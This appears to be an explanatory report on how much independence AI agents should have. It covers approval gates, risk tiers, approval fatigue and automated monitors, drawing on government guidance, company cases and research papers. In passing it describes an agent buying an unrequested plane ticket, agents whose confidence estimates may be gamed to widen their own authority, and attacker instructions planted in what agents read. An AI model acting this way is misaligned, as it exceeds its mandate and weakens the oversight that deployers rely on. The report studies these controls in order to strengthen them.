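# Matching AI agent independence to stakes, reversibility and verifiability

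## What does it mean to match an agent's independence to its task?

An AI agent is a software system that chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal. Most current agents run on a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Chatbots write text for people to read, while agents also pass their output to other software, which can send messages, edit files, update databases or move money. Anyone who uses an agent must decide how much it may do before a person checks its work. Under a widely shared rule, the agent may act alone if a mistake would do little harm or if someone could easily undo or catch it. Otherwise, it must wait for a person's approval.

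### The agent and its reach

Definitions of an agent vary. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that deploy agents, lists independent planning, decision-making and action over several steps as the usual features. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines an agent more simply as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or calling outside services. A tool call is a single request by the agent to outside software, such as to read a file or pay a bill.

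An agent in a company's accounts-payable department, which pays suppliers, might read incoming invoices, draft and send emails to suppliers, change the bank details on file for them, and pay bills. The software firm that built the agent is its developer, the company that puts it to work is the deployer, and the clerk who gives it tasks is the user. SAP, the German business-software company, advertises a similar agent that processes payment requests from documents and emails and triggers the payments. *AI in Accounts Payable*, by the payment-software vendor Tipalti, describes a more cautious arrangement, in which the AI reads and sorts the data but a person must approve the release of payments and any change to supplier records.

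The two vendors differ over how freely the software may act, which IMDA divides into action space and autonomy. Action space is the range of actions an agent can take, which depends on its tools and the permissions on those tools. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent can decide how to act toward its goal, which depends on how detailed its instructions are and how closely people are involved. An agent that sorts invoices overnight, unsupervised, has a lot of autonomy but a tiny action space. If it had the company's banking credentials but had to ask the clerk before each transfer, it would have a large action space and little autonomy.

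Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, draw the same distinction for public offices and other regulated settings, using "agency" for roughly what IMDA calls action space. They find that either agency or autonomy can be high if the other is low. An official can trigger each update of a record through a powerful agent, and an agent with read-only access can scan new legislation and post briefings without supervision. Problems arise when both are high, because people then have few chances to correct an error before it takes effect. Safin and Balta advise reducing what the agent can do as its autonomy grows, until the model can handle what remains on its own. Their trade-off curve is a sketch that isn't based on measurements, but a deployer who is worried about an agent can still take away a tool as well as add a supervisor.

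### Stakes, error, reversibility and verifiability

Four properties determine which actions deserve worry. Stakes are the size of the harm, to anyone affected, if an action turns out to be wrong. Likelihood of error is the chance that it will be wrong. Reversibility is whether anyone can undo the consequences, and if so, who can, how quickly and with how much effort. Verifiability is how easily and reliably someone other than the agent can tell whether the work is right. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on how people and AI systems should hand tasks to one another, distinguishes all four under slightly different names. It calls stakes "criticality", and its "uncertainty" covers ambiguity in the surroundings and the inputs as well as the odds of success. To illustrate reversibility, it contrasts sending an external email with drafting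 one, and deleting a database with flagging an entry in it. It gives mathematical proofs and formally verified code as examples of high verifiability, and open-ended research as an example of low verifiability.

The properties do not rise and fall together. Suppose the accounts-payable agent could also place orders, and bought €300,000 of steel on terms that allow free cancellation for two days. The stakes are high because an unnoticed error would cost the company a lot of money, but the order is fully reversible for those two days. A misspelled greeting on the company's public social-media page does little harm, but it can't be fully reversed, because people may have read and perhaps copied the post before it is deleted.

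Verifiability also varies independently. Anyone can recompute the total on an invoice in seconds. It is much harder to tell whether an email asking for a change of bank details really came from the supplier, because a fraudster's email may look the same, and the clerk may have to telephone a number already on file. The change itself is easy to reverse until the next payment goes out, because somebody can type the old account number back in. IMDA notes more generally that a modification becomes hard to reverse once it triggers later obligations, such as a contract or a sale.

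Undoing also presupposes that somebody has noticed. An early paper from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has a comic illustration. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), imagine a user outside Japan who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user finds out when it is too late for a refund. The purchase was reversible for as long as nobody knew about it. So the "or" in the common rule is too generous. An action that someone could undo, but whose errors nobody would spot in time, belongs with the irreversible ones. (Which actions really do allow an undo is a harder question than it looks.)

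Many frameworks combine the four properties into fewer. IMDA treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact, and counts reversibility as a factor in impact, along with the sensitivity of the data and the field's tolerance for error. Its list of factors, which it describes as non-exhaustive, omits verifiability. It includes autonomy among the factors that raise likelihood, reasoning that an agent using its own judgment is less predictable than one following a set procedure. That is sensible, but it means a deployer cannot first rate the risk of a use and then decide from the rating how much autonomy to allow. The rating already depends on an assumed level of autonomy, so the deployer has to redo it if that level changes.

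### Degrees of human involvement

For any given action a deployer usually chooses among four arrangements. The examples show one cautious way to set up the accounts-payable agent.

| Arrangement | How it works | Accounts-payable example |
|---|---|---|
| Act and log | The agent acts and leaves a record that someone may audit later | Reading an invoice and matching it to an order |
| Act and notify | The agent acts and alerts a person at once | Scheduling a small payment for tomorrow |
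| Wait for approval | The agent stops until a person says yes | Paying a large bill |
| Never act | The agent has no means of taking the action | Changing a supplier's bank details |

Logging and notifying differ in timing. A log helps an auditor find a pattern of errors weeks later, while a notification lets the clerk cancel tomorrow's payment today, so it is useful only while the action can still be undone. Unlike the other three options, "never act" removes the action from what the agent can do and leaves nothing for a supervisor to decide. For this, IMDA prefers access controls that stop the agent from calling a tool at all, because they are more dependable than a prompt telling it not to.

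An approval gate is a point where the agent must stop until a person says yes. IMDA describes a range of oversight, from a person reviewing every action, to approval at significant steps such as any write to a database, to approval only at critical steps such as a payment above a preset amount, to no approval, with audits afterwards. The person's task at the gate also varies. A yes or no may be enough for access to a database, while a long plan may call for editing. For high-risk actions, the organisation can require a written justification along with the decision.

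Safin and Balta distinguish such fixed gates from escalation, in which the agent passes a decision to a person because the case looks ambiguous, contradictory or outside its remit. A fixed gate applies however confident the agent is. Escalation spares people the easy cases, but it works only if the agent recognises the hard ones. They also argue that reversibility is a property of the action and does not depend on who authorised it. A manager's signature does not make a payment easier to recall. A deployer can, however, split an action in two, so that the agent freely prepares a draft or a pending record and the gate comes before the final, consequential step. For emails to suppliers, the obvious design is to let the agent write drafts freely and place the gate before sending.

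### What to rate

A tier is a class of actions or uses that share one rule for human involvement. A deployer first has to decide what to sort into tiers, and there are three common choices.

The broadest level at which to rate risk is the whole use case. IMDA's risk factors work at this level, helping an organisation judge whether an agent suits a particular job. Accounts payable, for example, would be rated risky because it moves money. If that rating alone determined the restrictions, the agent would be as restricted when reading an invoice as when paying one.

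Rating each type of task is more fine-grained. Dayos, a business-automation company whose practice IMDA describes, scored every type of request to its IT help desk on three questions: how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Password resets and changes to live systems came out at opposite ends of the scale. In accounts payable, the same exercise would rate reading invoices, emailing suppliers, editing bank details and paying bills separately.

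But actions of the same type can carry different risks. Paying €200 to an account a supplier has used for years is less risky than paying €200 to an account somebody entered yesterday. Rating each action individually captures this difference. Anthropic did this for research, using Claude to score almost a million individual tool calls from 1 to 10 for risk and, separately, for autonomy. Anthropic notes that because its method looks at each call in isolation, it cannot reconstruct how calls combine into longer sequences. It would score a hundred small payments to the same new account one by one and miss the pattern.

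### Where the rule came from

Managers had a version of this rule long before AI agents existed. A Los Angeles Times report, *Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos shares thoughts on corporate culture, decision-making and failure* (2016), quotes a shareholder letter in which Bezos described "Type 1" decisions as "consequential and irreversible or nearly irreversible" and called them one-way doors. In the following year's letter, Amazon's *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?*, he wrote that many decisions are two-way doors and need only a lightweight process. A later Amazon shareholder letter adds that people can make such decisions quickly and locally. The advice was at least as much about speed as about caution, because Bezos was complaining that large companies become slow by putting every decision through the same procedure.

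Shavit and colleagues applied similar reasoning to AI agents in 2023, when agents were built on GPT-4 and could do far less than today's. They wrote that some decisions, such as starting a large, irreversible financial transaction, may be too important to delegate if there is even a small chance of error, and that the user should explicitly authorise these. They also thought it might be prudent to bar some actions altogether, such as controlling weapons. For a wider range of actions, they suggested a ledger that the user can inspect, and said that actions people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those they approve beforehand. Most later schemes have recognisably similar elements. The paper left open how to decide which actions need approval, given how reliable a model has proved at the task.

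### Why approving every step stopped being practical

A deployer could avoid deciding which actions need human approval by requiring it for all of them. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, originally came close to this. By default, it asked before every file change and every command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which introduced an alternative in March 2026, describes that default as safe but says it prevented users from starting a large task and walking away. IMDA reaches the same conclusion for organisations in general, calling continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale.

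Frequent approval requests delay work, but the more serious problem is that they make people less careful. Shavit and colleagues had warned that people who must approve many decisions will approve each one quickly, and eventually without real review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users accept 97% of the permission prompts they see. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the figure alone is weak evidence of inattention. But the company also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt showed a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of them refused it. Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose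 than an employee would, and Anthropic was making the case for an automated replacement. Still, the decline over a session is what one would expect if the number of prompts wears people down.

Most of those prompts also concern actions that somebody could undo. Anthropic studied tool calls and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude classified the calls, and nearly half came from software engineering, so the share in an accounts-payable office could well be higher. A reversible action also isn't always minor, as the bank details show. Even so, a person who approves everything gives nearly all of their attention to actions that could be reversed.

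The same study suggests that, without guidance, people most often supervise the tasks that are easiest to supervise. People were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic says this is partly because approving each step gets harder as the steps multiply, and partly because experienced users, who may bring the more complex tasks, give the agent more freedom. In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers. A second model stops actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. For high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business runs on, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves.

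## How do researchers propose to sort agent actions into tiers?

Anyone who stops approving every step an agent takes needs a rule for which ones still need a person's approval. Researchers published several such rules in 2026. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) scores a whole agent on twelve dimensions, one of which grades reversibility from "fully reversible" to "irreversible or cascading". Several other proposals rate individual actions.

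### Stakes and reversibility

Bahidika (2026), in *Agentic Accountability*, sorts actions by their stakes and reversibility into four tiers: auto, notify, approve and forbid. Low-stakes, reversible actions need only a log, medium-stakes actions need a notification, and high-stakes or hard-to-reverse actions need a person's approval. The forbid tier covers catastrophic or irreversible actions, which the deployer can either remove from the agent's reach or allow only when several people authorise them.

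To apply the scheme, a deployer needs measurable stand-ins for stakes and reversibility. For stakes, Bahidika suggests the money at risk, the number of outsiders affected and the exposure to regulators. For reversibility, the stand-ins are whether software can roll the action back automatically, how long that remains possible, and whether outsiders can see the action. Deployers choose the cut-off values and must document them for auditors. They must also consider context, since an email might be sent automatically in a test environment but need approval when sent from an executive's account.

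The default tiers for finance let an agent read an account balance automatically and pay a scheduled bill as long as it sends a notification. The agent needs approval for a transfer above a threshold and may not enter into contracts. These defaults do not quite follow from Bahidika's definitions, which list moving funds as high-stakes and would therefore require a person to approve every scheduled bill. Bahidika also treats external messages inconsistently, defining them as medium-stakes but later using them as an example of what needs approval. The defaults are more practical, but a deployer who worked from the definitions would build a different system.

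### A test on past incidents

Bahidika tried the scheme on the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses involving AI that held 1,449 incidents in April 2026. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, had labelled 214 of them in detail, and 177 of those had labels complete enough to assign a tier. Of the 177, 121 (68%) fell into auto, 9 into notify, 6 into approve and 41 (23%) into forbid. The shares depend heavily on the sample. Among 72 incidents labelled under an earlier CSET scheme, only 7% fell into forbid. Hoffmann (2025) notes in the CSET report *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that the centre had not chosen its labelled incidents at random and that they did not represent the whole database.

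The pilot reports agreement between CSET's annotators as Cohen's kappa. Two people who sort incidents into tiers will sometimes agree by luck, especially if most incidents belong in one tier, and kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that two annotators agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agree. Three pairs of annotators scored 0.58, 0.75 and 0.77 on the tiers, though the 0.75 is based on only eight incidents. If both members of a pair used the tiers in the proportions above, they would agree by chance on about 52% of incidents, so a kappa of 0.58 would mean that they agreed on about 80% of incidents, and 0.77 on about 89%.

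That is respectable, but the annotators labelled the harm and autonomy in past incidents rather than choosing tiers. Bahidika then converted their labels into tiers with a fixed grid. The pilot did not test whether two deployers would put the same planned action in the same tier.

Bahidika also uses the pilot to make an unsound claim about prevention, that the forbid tier would have banned autonomous action or required several people to authorise it in 26 (63%) of the 41 incidents where AI had caused tangible harm.

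The main problem is that the tiers were based on harm that had already happened, while a gate has to work before the agent acts. The grid replaced stakes and reversibility with the level of harm and the level of autonomy, and it put any incident with actual tangible harm in the forbid tier. A payment the accounts-payable agent submits to a fraudster may look exactly like an honest one, so a rule strict enough to forbid it would forbid honest payments too. Bahidika acknowledges that the analysis assumes perfect enforcement and does not estimate false positives.

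The harm labels do not measure severity either. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* explains that they record whether harm happened, nearly happened or might happen later, and it leaves severity to future work. Any injury counts as tangible harm, even scraped skin, so the "severe" incidents in the pilot can range from grazes to deaths. "Negligible" only means that the annotators found no tangible harm or risk of it. CSET records discrimination and rights violations separately, so some of the 68% in the auto tier may have been serious.

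The counts are also inconsistent. Bahidika's grid places every severe incident in the forbid tier, regardless of autonomy, for a total of 41 incidents in that tier. But the prevention analysis assigns only a notification to the 15 severe incidents with low autonomy.

Worse, Bahidika reads CSET's autonomy levels 1, 2 and 3 as low, medium and high, which seems to be backwards. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, at level 1 the system ran without human oversight, at level 2 a person watched and could override it, and at level 3 it made suggestions and a person chose whether to follow them. So the 26 supposedly preventable events are those in which a person was already watching (11) or deciding (15), and the 15 that would get only a notification are the fully autonomous ones. A ban on autonomous action would have changed nothing where a person already made the decision, although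 a second signature might have helped.

Correcting the scale barely changes the distribution of the 177 incidents across the four tiers, which becomes 122, 8, 6 and 41, because harm alone determines the tier of 160 of them. The tiers may still be a useful worksheet for deployers, but the pilot provides no evidence that they prevent harm. Bahidika also sketches a detector for sequences of low-tier actions that add up to a high-tier one, but has not tested it.

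### Five criteria instead of two

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, writes about software security, where AI models now write code, defend it and search it for flaws. The proposed rule considers stakes (which Ghanem calls "consequence"), reversibility and verifiability, and treats reversibility as the most important. It also adds two criteria:

- Time-criticality is high when the action must happen sooner than a competent person could review it.
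- Adversarial exposure is high when an attacker can shape what the agent reads, or when the action touches the models and safeguards themselves.

Together the five criteria determine the most autonomy that an action may have.

| Highest level allowed | How it works | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | The agent acts, and people learn of it afterwards or not at all | Undo is automatic and fast, consequence is low, verifiability is high and adversarial exposure is low |
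| Bounded autonomy | The agent acts within limits that a person set in advance; a supervisor can veto actions and audits a sample | The action is reversible or verifiable and there is no time for review, or it misses just one condition for full autonomy |
| Approved autonomy | The agent prepares each action and a person approves it | Consequence is high or reversibility is low, and there is time for an informed review |
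| Advisory | The agent informs, and a person decides and acts | Verifiability is low, and consequence or adversarial exposure is high |
| Always human | A person decides | The decision changes the system's requirements or the agent's limits, retrains a model or disables a control |

Time pressure can rule out approval. If a computer on the company's network is sending stolen data to an attacker, the data may be gone before anyone has read the agent's request to disconnect it. Ghanem expects organisations to remove an approval step in such cases because it is a bottleneck. They can then either let the agent act alone or bar it from taking the action. If the agent is to act alone, an accountable person must define in advance which fast actions it may take, such as blocking a suspicious internet address for a limited time.

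The paper's text is a safer guide than the rule itself because it requires that the organisation be able to reverse such actions soon enough. The rule also allows urgent actions that are verifiable but irreversible. If an invoice matches an order, a literal reading of the rule could let the accounts-payable agent release an urgent €80,000 payment that nobody can recall.

Verifiability can also be tested precisely. A second AI model is a poor check on an agent if it makes the same mistakes, which is likely if both come from the same model family. Ghanem proposes dividing the rate at which the checker misses the agent's errors by the rate at which it misses errors from an independent source. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. If a checker misses 30% of the agent's errors but only 10% of planted independent errors, the ratio is 3, and a deployer who relied on the 10% figure would let through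 three times as many errors as expected.

Applying the rule still takes judgment. A high-consequence action that is reversible, verifiable and safe from attackers qualifies for bounded autonomy because it misses only one condition for full autonomy. Its high consequence also qualifies it for approval, and the rule provides no way to choose between the two tiers. Ghanem leaves the thresholds for "high" and "low" to each organisation, and concedes that this makes results hard to compare.

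### One agent under two rules

The two rules place some of the accounts-payable agent's actions in different tiers. Bahidika's defaults cover scheduled bills, large transfers and read-only tasks. The other placements below are one reasonable reading of each rule.

| Action | Bahidika | Ghanem |
|---|---|---|
| Match an invoice to an order | Auto | Bounded autonomy, because outsiders write the invoices |
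| Schedule a small bill that the clerk can cancel until tomorrow | Notify | Bounded autonomy |
| Pay a large bill | Approve | Approved autonomy |
| Change a supplier's bank details after an email request | Notify | Advisory |
| Hold a suspicious payment minutes before the bank's cut-off | Notify or approve, depending on the stakes | Bounded autonomy |

The rules nearly agree on ordinary payments and differ most on changes to bank details. Bahidika says changes to internal records usually belong in the notify tier, and a change to bank details is reversible until the next payment. Ghanem's rule limits the agent to an advisory role because the emailed request has low verifiability and high adversarial exposure. Ghanem's result is better because a notification helps only if the clerk can recognise the fraud from it. A careful deployer could reach the same result with Bahidika's tiers by rating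 the change as high-stakes, but would have to consider the possibility of fraud without being prompted.

The suspicious payment shows why it helps to consider time. A hold is easy to lift, whereas a request for approval might reach the clerk after the money has left. If the deployer rated every payment-related action as high-stakes, the agent would need approval even to place a hold, and the delay would help the fraudster.

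### Confidence that rises with severity

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, propose a boundary that can move with the evidence for an action, whereas a fixed tier treats the action the same way however strong the evidence is. Their "delegation envelope" is the set of actions that an agent may take alone because someone has approved the rules for them in advance. To fall within it, an action must match what the user asked for, rest on sources that the organisation accepts, and follow a permitted procedure, and the agent must have the authority to take it.

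Software often has to infer these things from ordinary language or from documents, so it cannot be certain of them. Armesto and Kolb therefore also define a version with probabilities. An action *a* lies inside the envelope if

Pr(all four conditions hold) ≥ α(R(*a*))

Here R(*a*) is the severity of the action, meaning how bad a mistake would be, and α is how confident the system must be that an action of that severity is authorised. As severity increases, α may stay level or rise, but it may not fall.

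Suppose a company requires 90% confidence to pay a €50 invoice and 99.9% to pay a €50,000 one. If the four conditions are independent and the agent is 97% sure of each, it is only about 89% sure that they all hold (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89), so even the small invoice would go to a person. The emailed change of bank details would fail because its source is doubtful. If the clerk confirmed the request by phoning the supplier, the same change could fall inside the envelope.

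Armesto and Kolb illustrate the idea with an agent that rebooks business trips. It may act alone on a domestic trip if the traveller stays in the same cabin and the fare rises by no more than 200. Within those limits it can place a hold on a fare and draft a notice to the traveller. It must ask about an increase close to the cap, and it needs approval to change an international trip.

The formula's results are only as reliable as the numbers a deployer enters. Armesto and Kolb do not specify how steeply α should rise, and the formula accounts for reversibility only to the extent that the severity score or the permitted procedure reflects it. They also warn that a system's estimates may be miscalibrated or gamed. An overconfident agent would in effect expand the range of actions it can take on its own.

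The paper has no experiment, but it proposes measuring how often an agent takes unauthorised actions without asking and how often it asks about actions it could have taken alone. A deployer needs both measures, because an agent that escalates everything would score perfectly on the first and be useless.

### Able to act, but not allowed to

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil that rates an agent's capability and its permission to act separately, each on five levels. The capability level caps the permission level, and reviewers lower the permission level further if they find the risk unacceptable. If the risk remains unacceptable even under full human control, the application needs a redesign.

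One ExxonMobil system supports oil and gas field engineers, who review about 20,000 free-text reports a year. It can query databases, interpret drawings and calculate the equipment size a well needs. These abilities would qualify it to act under supervision, but ExxonMobil allows it only to give advice. Its conclusions often depend on engineering judgment, and nobody can check them against an independent source of truth. A sizing error is also irreversible once the equipment is installed in the well.

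ExxonMobil lets a second system find and repair gaps in drilling-sensor data under supervision. Staff can compare its output with the true data and reverse its repairs. The system could technically work without step-by-step supervision, but a careless repair could corrupt other data that depend on it. Both systems are capable of supervised action, but ExxonMobil permits it only for the one whose work people can check and undo.

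Even if an agent can only give advice, that advice still has to be verified. Zheng and colleagues argue that an engineer can catch a flawed recommendation before acting on it. But without an independent check, the engineer must rely on expertise alone, and the paper gives no figures for how often that is enough to catch the flaws.

An organisation can also overstate how much control people have. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes five autonomy tiers for finance firms. A firm may claim the tier that depends on human approval only if its approval log shows that people substantively reviewed the requests. A software setting that requires approval is not enough. A log showing that a clerk accepted every payment within two seconds would presumably fail.

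### Letting agents earn autonomy

Most of these rules are based on the action and give little weight to how often a particular agent gets it wrong. An international group of scientists, AI companies and government safety institutes, which met in Singapore in May 2026, recommended that developers use data on an agent's performance to decide when to relax approval requirements, instead of fixing its autonomy permanently. The group's principle on human oversight calls for people to make decisions at defined points, chosen according to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Its methods also include live monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight. If an agent passes work to other agents, the group says, whoever runs the coordinating software should keep oversight consistent along the whole chain.

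*HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a framework for teams of people and AI, also raises or lowers autonomy according to measurable criteria, and it gives every AI output a named human owner. According to Bara, as AI becomes more capable, managers find it harder to justify the cost of oversight, even as the consequences of going without it grow.

An error-free record is also limited evidence that an agent is reliable. If an agent pays 300 invoices without an error, its error rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it errs less than once in 10,000 payments would take about 30,000 payments without a mistake, and future payments would have to resemble them. A company could therefore relax approval for frequent small payments long before it had enough evidence to do so for rare large ones.

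Almost all of these proposals consider severity and reversibility, and several let an agent prepare an action for a person to complete. They cover other properties less consistently. Bahidika's two axes omit verifiability, and only Ghanem's rule makes exposure to attackers a separate criterion. Bahidika, Ghanem, and Armesto and Kolb all leave the crucial thresholds to the deployer. The proposals also provide little evidence of how well they work. Neither Ghanem nor Armesto and Kolb report any experiments, and Zheng and colleagues describe working systems but do not count the errors their limits prevented or the useful work they delayed.

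## How do companies and governments decide how much an agent may do?

A company with dozens of agents has to choose and write down the thresholds that researchers can leave to deployers. It can do this with a governance matrix, a table with a row for each use of an agent. The company scores each use on an agreed set of factors, converts the scores into a tier and attaches controls to the tier, such as an approval gate or a limit on which tools the agent can call. Someone must also be responsible for each row and review it when the agent or its job changes.

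### Singapore's risk factors

Singapore's government has published guidance on how to do the scoring. Its digital ministry, MDDI, announced the framework in January 2026 in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, describing it as the first in the world to guide businesses comprehensively on deploying agents. IMDA published version 1.5 in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it in June.

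IMDA first asks whether an agent is needed, since software that follows fixed steps may suit the job better. It then lists five factors that affect the impact of a failure and five that affect its likelihood, with an example of lower and higher risk for each.

| Factor | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Impact** | | |
| Tolerance for error | Summarising internal meetings | Carrying out financial transactions |
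| Sensitive data | Public information only | Customers' personal data |
| Access to external systems | Internal or isolated tools | Sending data to other companies' services |
| Scope of actions | Reading, with a few set tools | Changing data, or operating a whole computer |
| Reversibility | Scheduling meetings | Emailing people outside the organisation |
| **Likelihood** | | |
| Autonomy | Following a set procedure | Using its own judgment at every step |
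| Task complexity | Pulling action points from a transcript | Applying a nuanced data-sharing policy |
| Exposure to external systems | A knowledge base that trusted staff maintain | The open web |
| Outside provider | An agent built in-house | A vendor's agent that reveals little of its workings |
| System complexity | One agent working through steps in order | Several agents that decide together and hand over tasks |

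External systems appear twice because they create two different problems. An agent that can reach them may leak data or overload them, and what it reads there may contain an attacker's instructions. A company that added up its scores would therefore count a single connection twice. IMDA doesn't provide weights or cut-offs, so each organisation has to decide how much each factor matters and where to set the boundaries between tiers.

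IMDA counts external emails, contracts and sales as hard to reverse. Its examples of irreversible actions that may need approval are permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. If a company applied those examples literally, a clerk would have to approve every acknowledgement the accounts-payable agent sends to a supplier. The agent can't unsend an acknowledgement, but a wrong one rarely does much harm, so a company needs to consider stakes as well as reversibility before it requires approval for a whole class of messages.

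IMDA also suggests requiring approval for unusual behaviour, such as an agent choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. A matrix alone would miss such cases, because its rows describe types of work but not what a normal instance looks like. For accounts payable, the equivalent might be an invoice for three times a supplier's usual amount. Users can add their own limits, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain price. If the approver is unreachable, IMDA recommends that the system refuse the action by default. Once the controls are in place, the organisation has to judge whether it can accept the remaining risk.

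IMDA has turned these principles into specific advice for one product, OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run through chat apps such as Telegram and Slack. Its makers launched it with few security controls. IMDA advises organisations not to deploy it unmodified in systems that handle sensitive data or financial transactions. It recommends using several agents with narrow roles rather than one with unrestricted access, and asks deployers to test the limits by having the agent attempt forbidden actions.

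### Sorting IT tickets at Dayos

Dayos applied the whole procedure to its own IT help desk. It replaced its ticketing software with an agent that reads each internal request, judges how urgent and complex it is, and either resolves it or passes it to a person. Before launch, Dayos sorted ticket types into three tiers using its scores for severity, reversibility and the feasibility of human oversight.

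| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status enquiries | Propose a fix, adjust it until the employee confirms, and close the ticket; a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Changes to the ledger's list of accounts, corrections to data links between systems, failed connections | Find the probable cause and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve before anything runs |
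| 3: high severity, limited reversibility | 10% | Changes to live systems, security settings and permissions | Nothing |

For each Tier 1 action, the agent records how it classified the ticket and how confident it was, so the auditor can check both the classification and the fix. Dayos says it will reconsider some Tier 3 actions once safeguards such as real-time anomaly detection have proved effective in live use.

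The first tier is riskier than "fully reversible" suggests. Only the person who asked for a fix confirms it, so an impostor who asks the agent to reset a colleague's password will also be the one who confirms the reset. Dayos can reset the password again, but it can't undo whatever the impostor read or sent in the meantime, and the audit may come days later or skip that ticket. Access requests have the same problem. It is also unclear why they are in Tier 1 when permission changes are in Tier 3. Dayos may distinguish routine access from administrator rights, but its published tiers don't make that distinction.

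The question about oversight is also ambiguous. If nobody can realistically review an action, a company could conclude that requiring approval is pointless and let the agent act alone, or that the agent shouldn't take the action at all. Dayos doesn't explain whether a low oversight score favors more or less independence, or how it combines the three scores.

Much also depends on how well the agent sorts requests. If it classifies a request for administrator rights as routine, no engineer will see the ticket. The error would be harmless if the agent lacked permission to grant such rights, which is a good reason to enforce the tiers through access controls as well as the agent's judgment.

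### MSD and OCBC

The drugmaker MSD, which has 75,000 employees, rates whole agents, whereas Dayos rates types of request. MSD assigns each agent one of five levels of agency based on what the agent can do, which data it can use and how closely people oversee it. Before deployment, agents at the lower levels go through a light review, those in the middle go through an AI impact assessment, and those higher up go to the company's systems architects, with testing where appropriate. MSD considers monitoring insufficient for the highest levels. It is building software that enforces its policies while an agent runs, and it won't enable those levels until the software is in place.

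Giving each agent a single level may be more manageable for a company with hundreds of agents than scoring every action. But an agent that mostly reads documents and can also send them to a regulator gets the same level for both. MSD partly compensates by limiting where agents can act. By default, an agent that comes with a vendor's software may work only inside that vendor's products, because the vendor is unlikely to have tested every action that crosses into another company's system.

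The Singaporean bank OCBC does not let its agents make decisions in one sensitive process. Staff at its private-banking subsidiary, Bank of Singapore, have to document where a client's wealth came from. Agents now extract the relevant facts from tax filings, company reports and property documents, and draft the memo. Each agent has a narrow task, such as extraction, drafting or checking, and starts only when a preset workflow triggers it. People validate and approve the result.

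Even a draft can mislead a reviewer. If the agents overlook a dividend statement that contradicts the client's story, someone who reads only the finished memo has no reason to look for it. OCBC reduces this risk by also having people check the agents' assessment of the documents before the memo is written.

Other firms in IMDA's collection divide authority differently. Tencent sets its coding agent's default permissions by type of command, and Terminal 3 gives its payroll agent a signed authorisation for each monthly run.

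These cases show that companies can operate such schemes, but they provide little evidence that the schemes prevent harm. The companies supplied the accounts themselves, and MDDI had invited examples of responsible deployment, so a firm whose tiers had failed had little reason to come forward. The companies mainly report savings. Dayos retired its old ticketing system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. Cyber Sierra, a compliance-software company in the same collection, cut a questionnaire task from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. Dayos, MSD and OCBC don't report error rates or compare their results with those of a similar team that used no tiers.

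It would help to know how many Tier 1 tickets Dayos's auditors had to correct and how many Tier 2 fixes its engineers rejected. Many corrections in Tier 1 would suggest that the tier is too permissive. Very few rejections in Tier 2 would be harder to interpret. The agent might be excellent, or the engineers might be approving fixes without looking, which IMDA warns that low override rates can indicate.

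### A written mandate for each deployment

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook produced with the consultancy Capgemini, reports that organisations in early deployments could describe what an agent was able to do, but had no consistent way to decide what it was authorised to do in a particular workflow. To address this, it proposes an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, a living document whose seven sections cover the agent's identity and scope, operating context, authority, controls, test evidence, monitoring and sign-offs. A company that uses the same agent in two workflows writes two profiles.

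The section on authority resembles a set of tiers, with the company classing actions as permitted, conditional or prohibited. The company also keeps a register of "consequential events", meaning those with a significant legal, financial, security, safety, ethical or reputational impact. For each one, the register records why the action matters, whether it is reversible, which checkpoint applies, who approves it and where the case goes if there is a problem. In accounts payable, an entry might cover any payment above €10,000. It would record that the company could lose the money, that the bank may be unable to recall it, that the clerk must approve the payment and that doubtful cases go to the finance director. The Forum accepts that a checkpoint needn't always involve a person, and that at large scale a fixed rule in software can serve as the checkpoint.

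The Forum's order of steps helps with a difficulty in IMDA's method, where the risk rating already depends on the agent's autonomy. Teams first define the agent's role, tools and architecture, then classify the risk of that specific design, and then set the limits. The same model can be harmless in one design and dangerous in another, depending on whether it can send messages or trigger payments. If the team later adds a tool or relaxes a gate, it has to update the profile and produce new evidence, so the rating can't go out of date.

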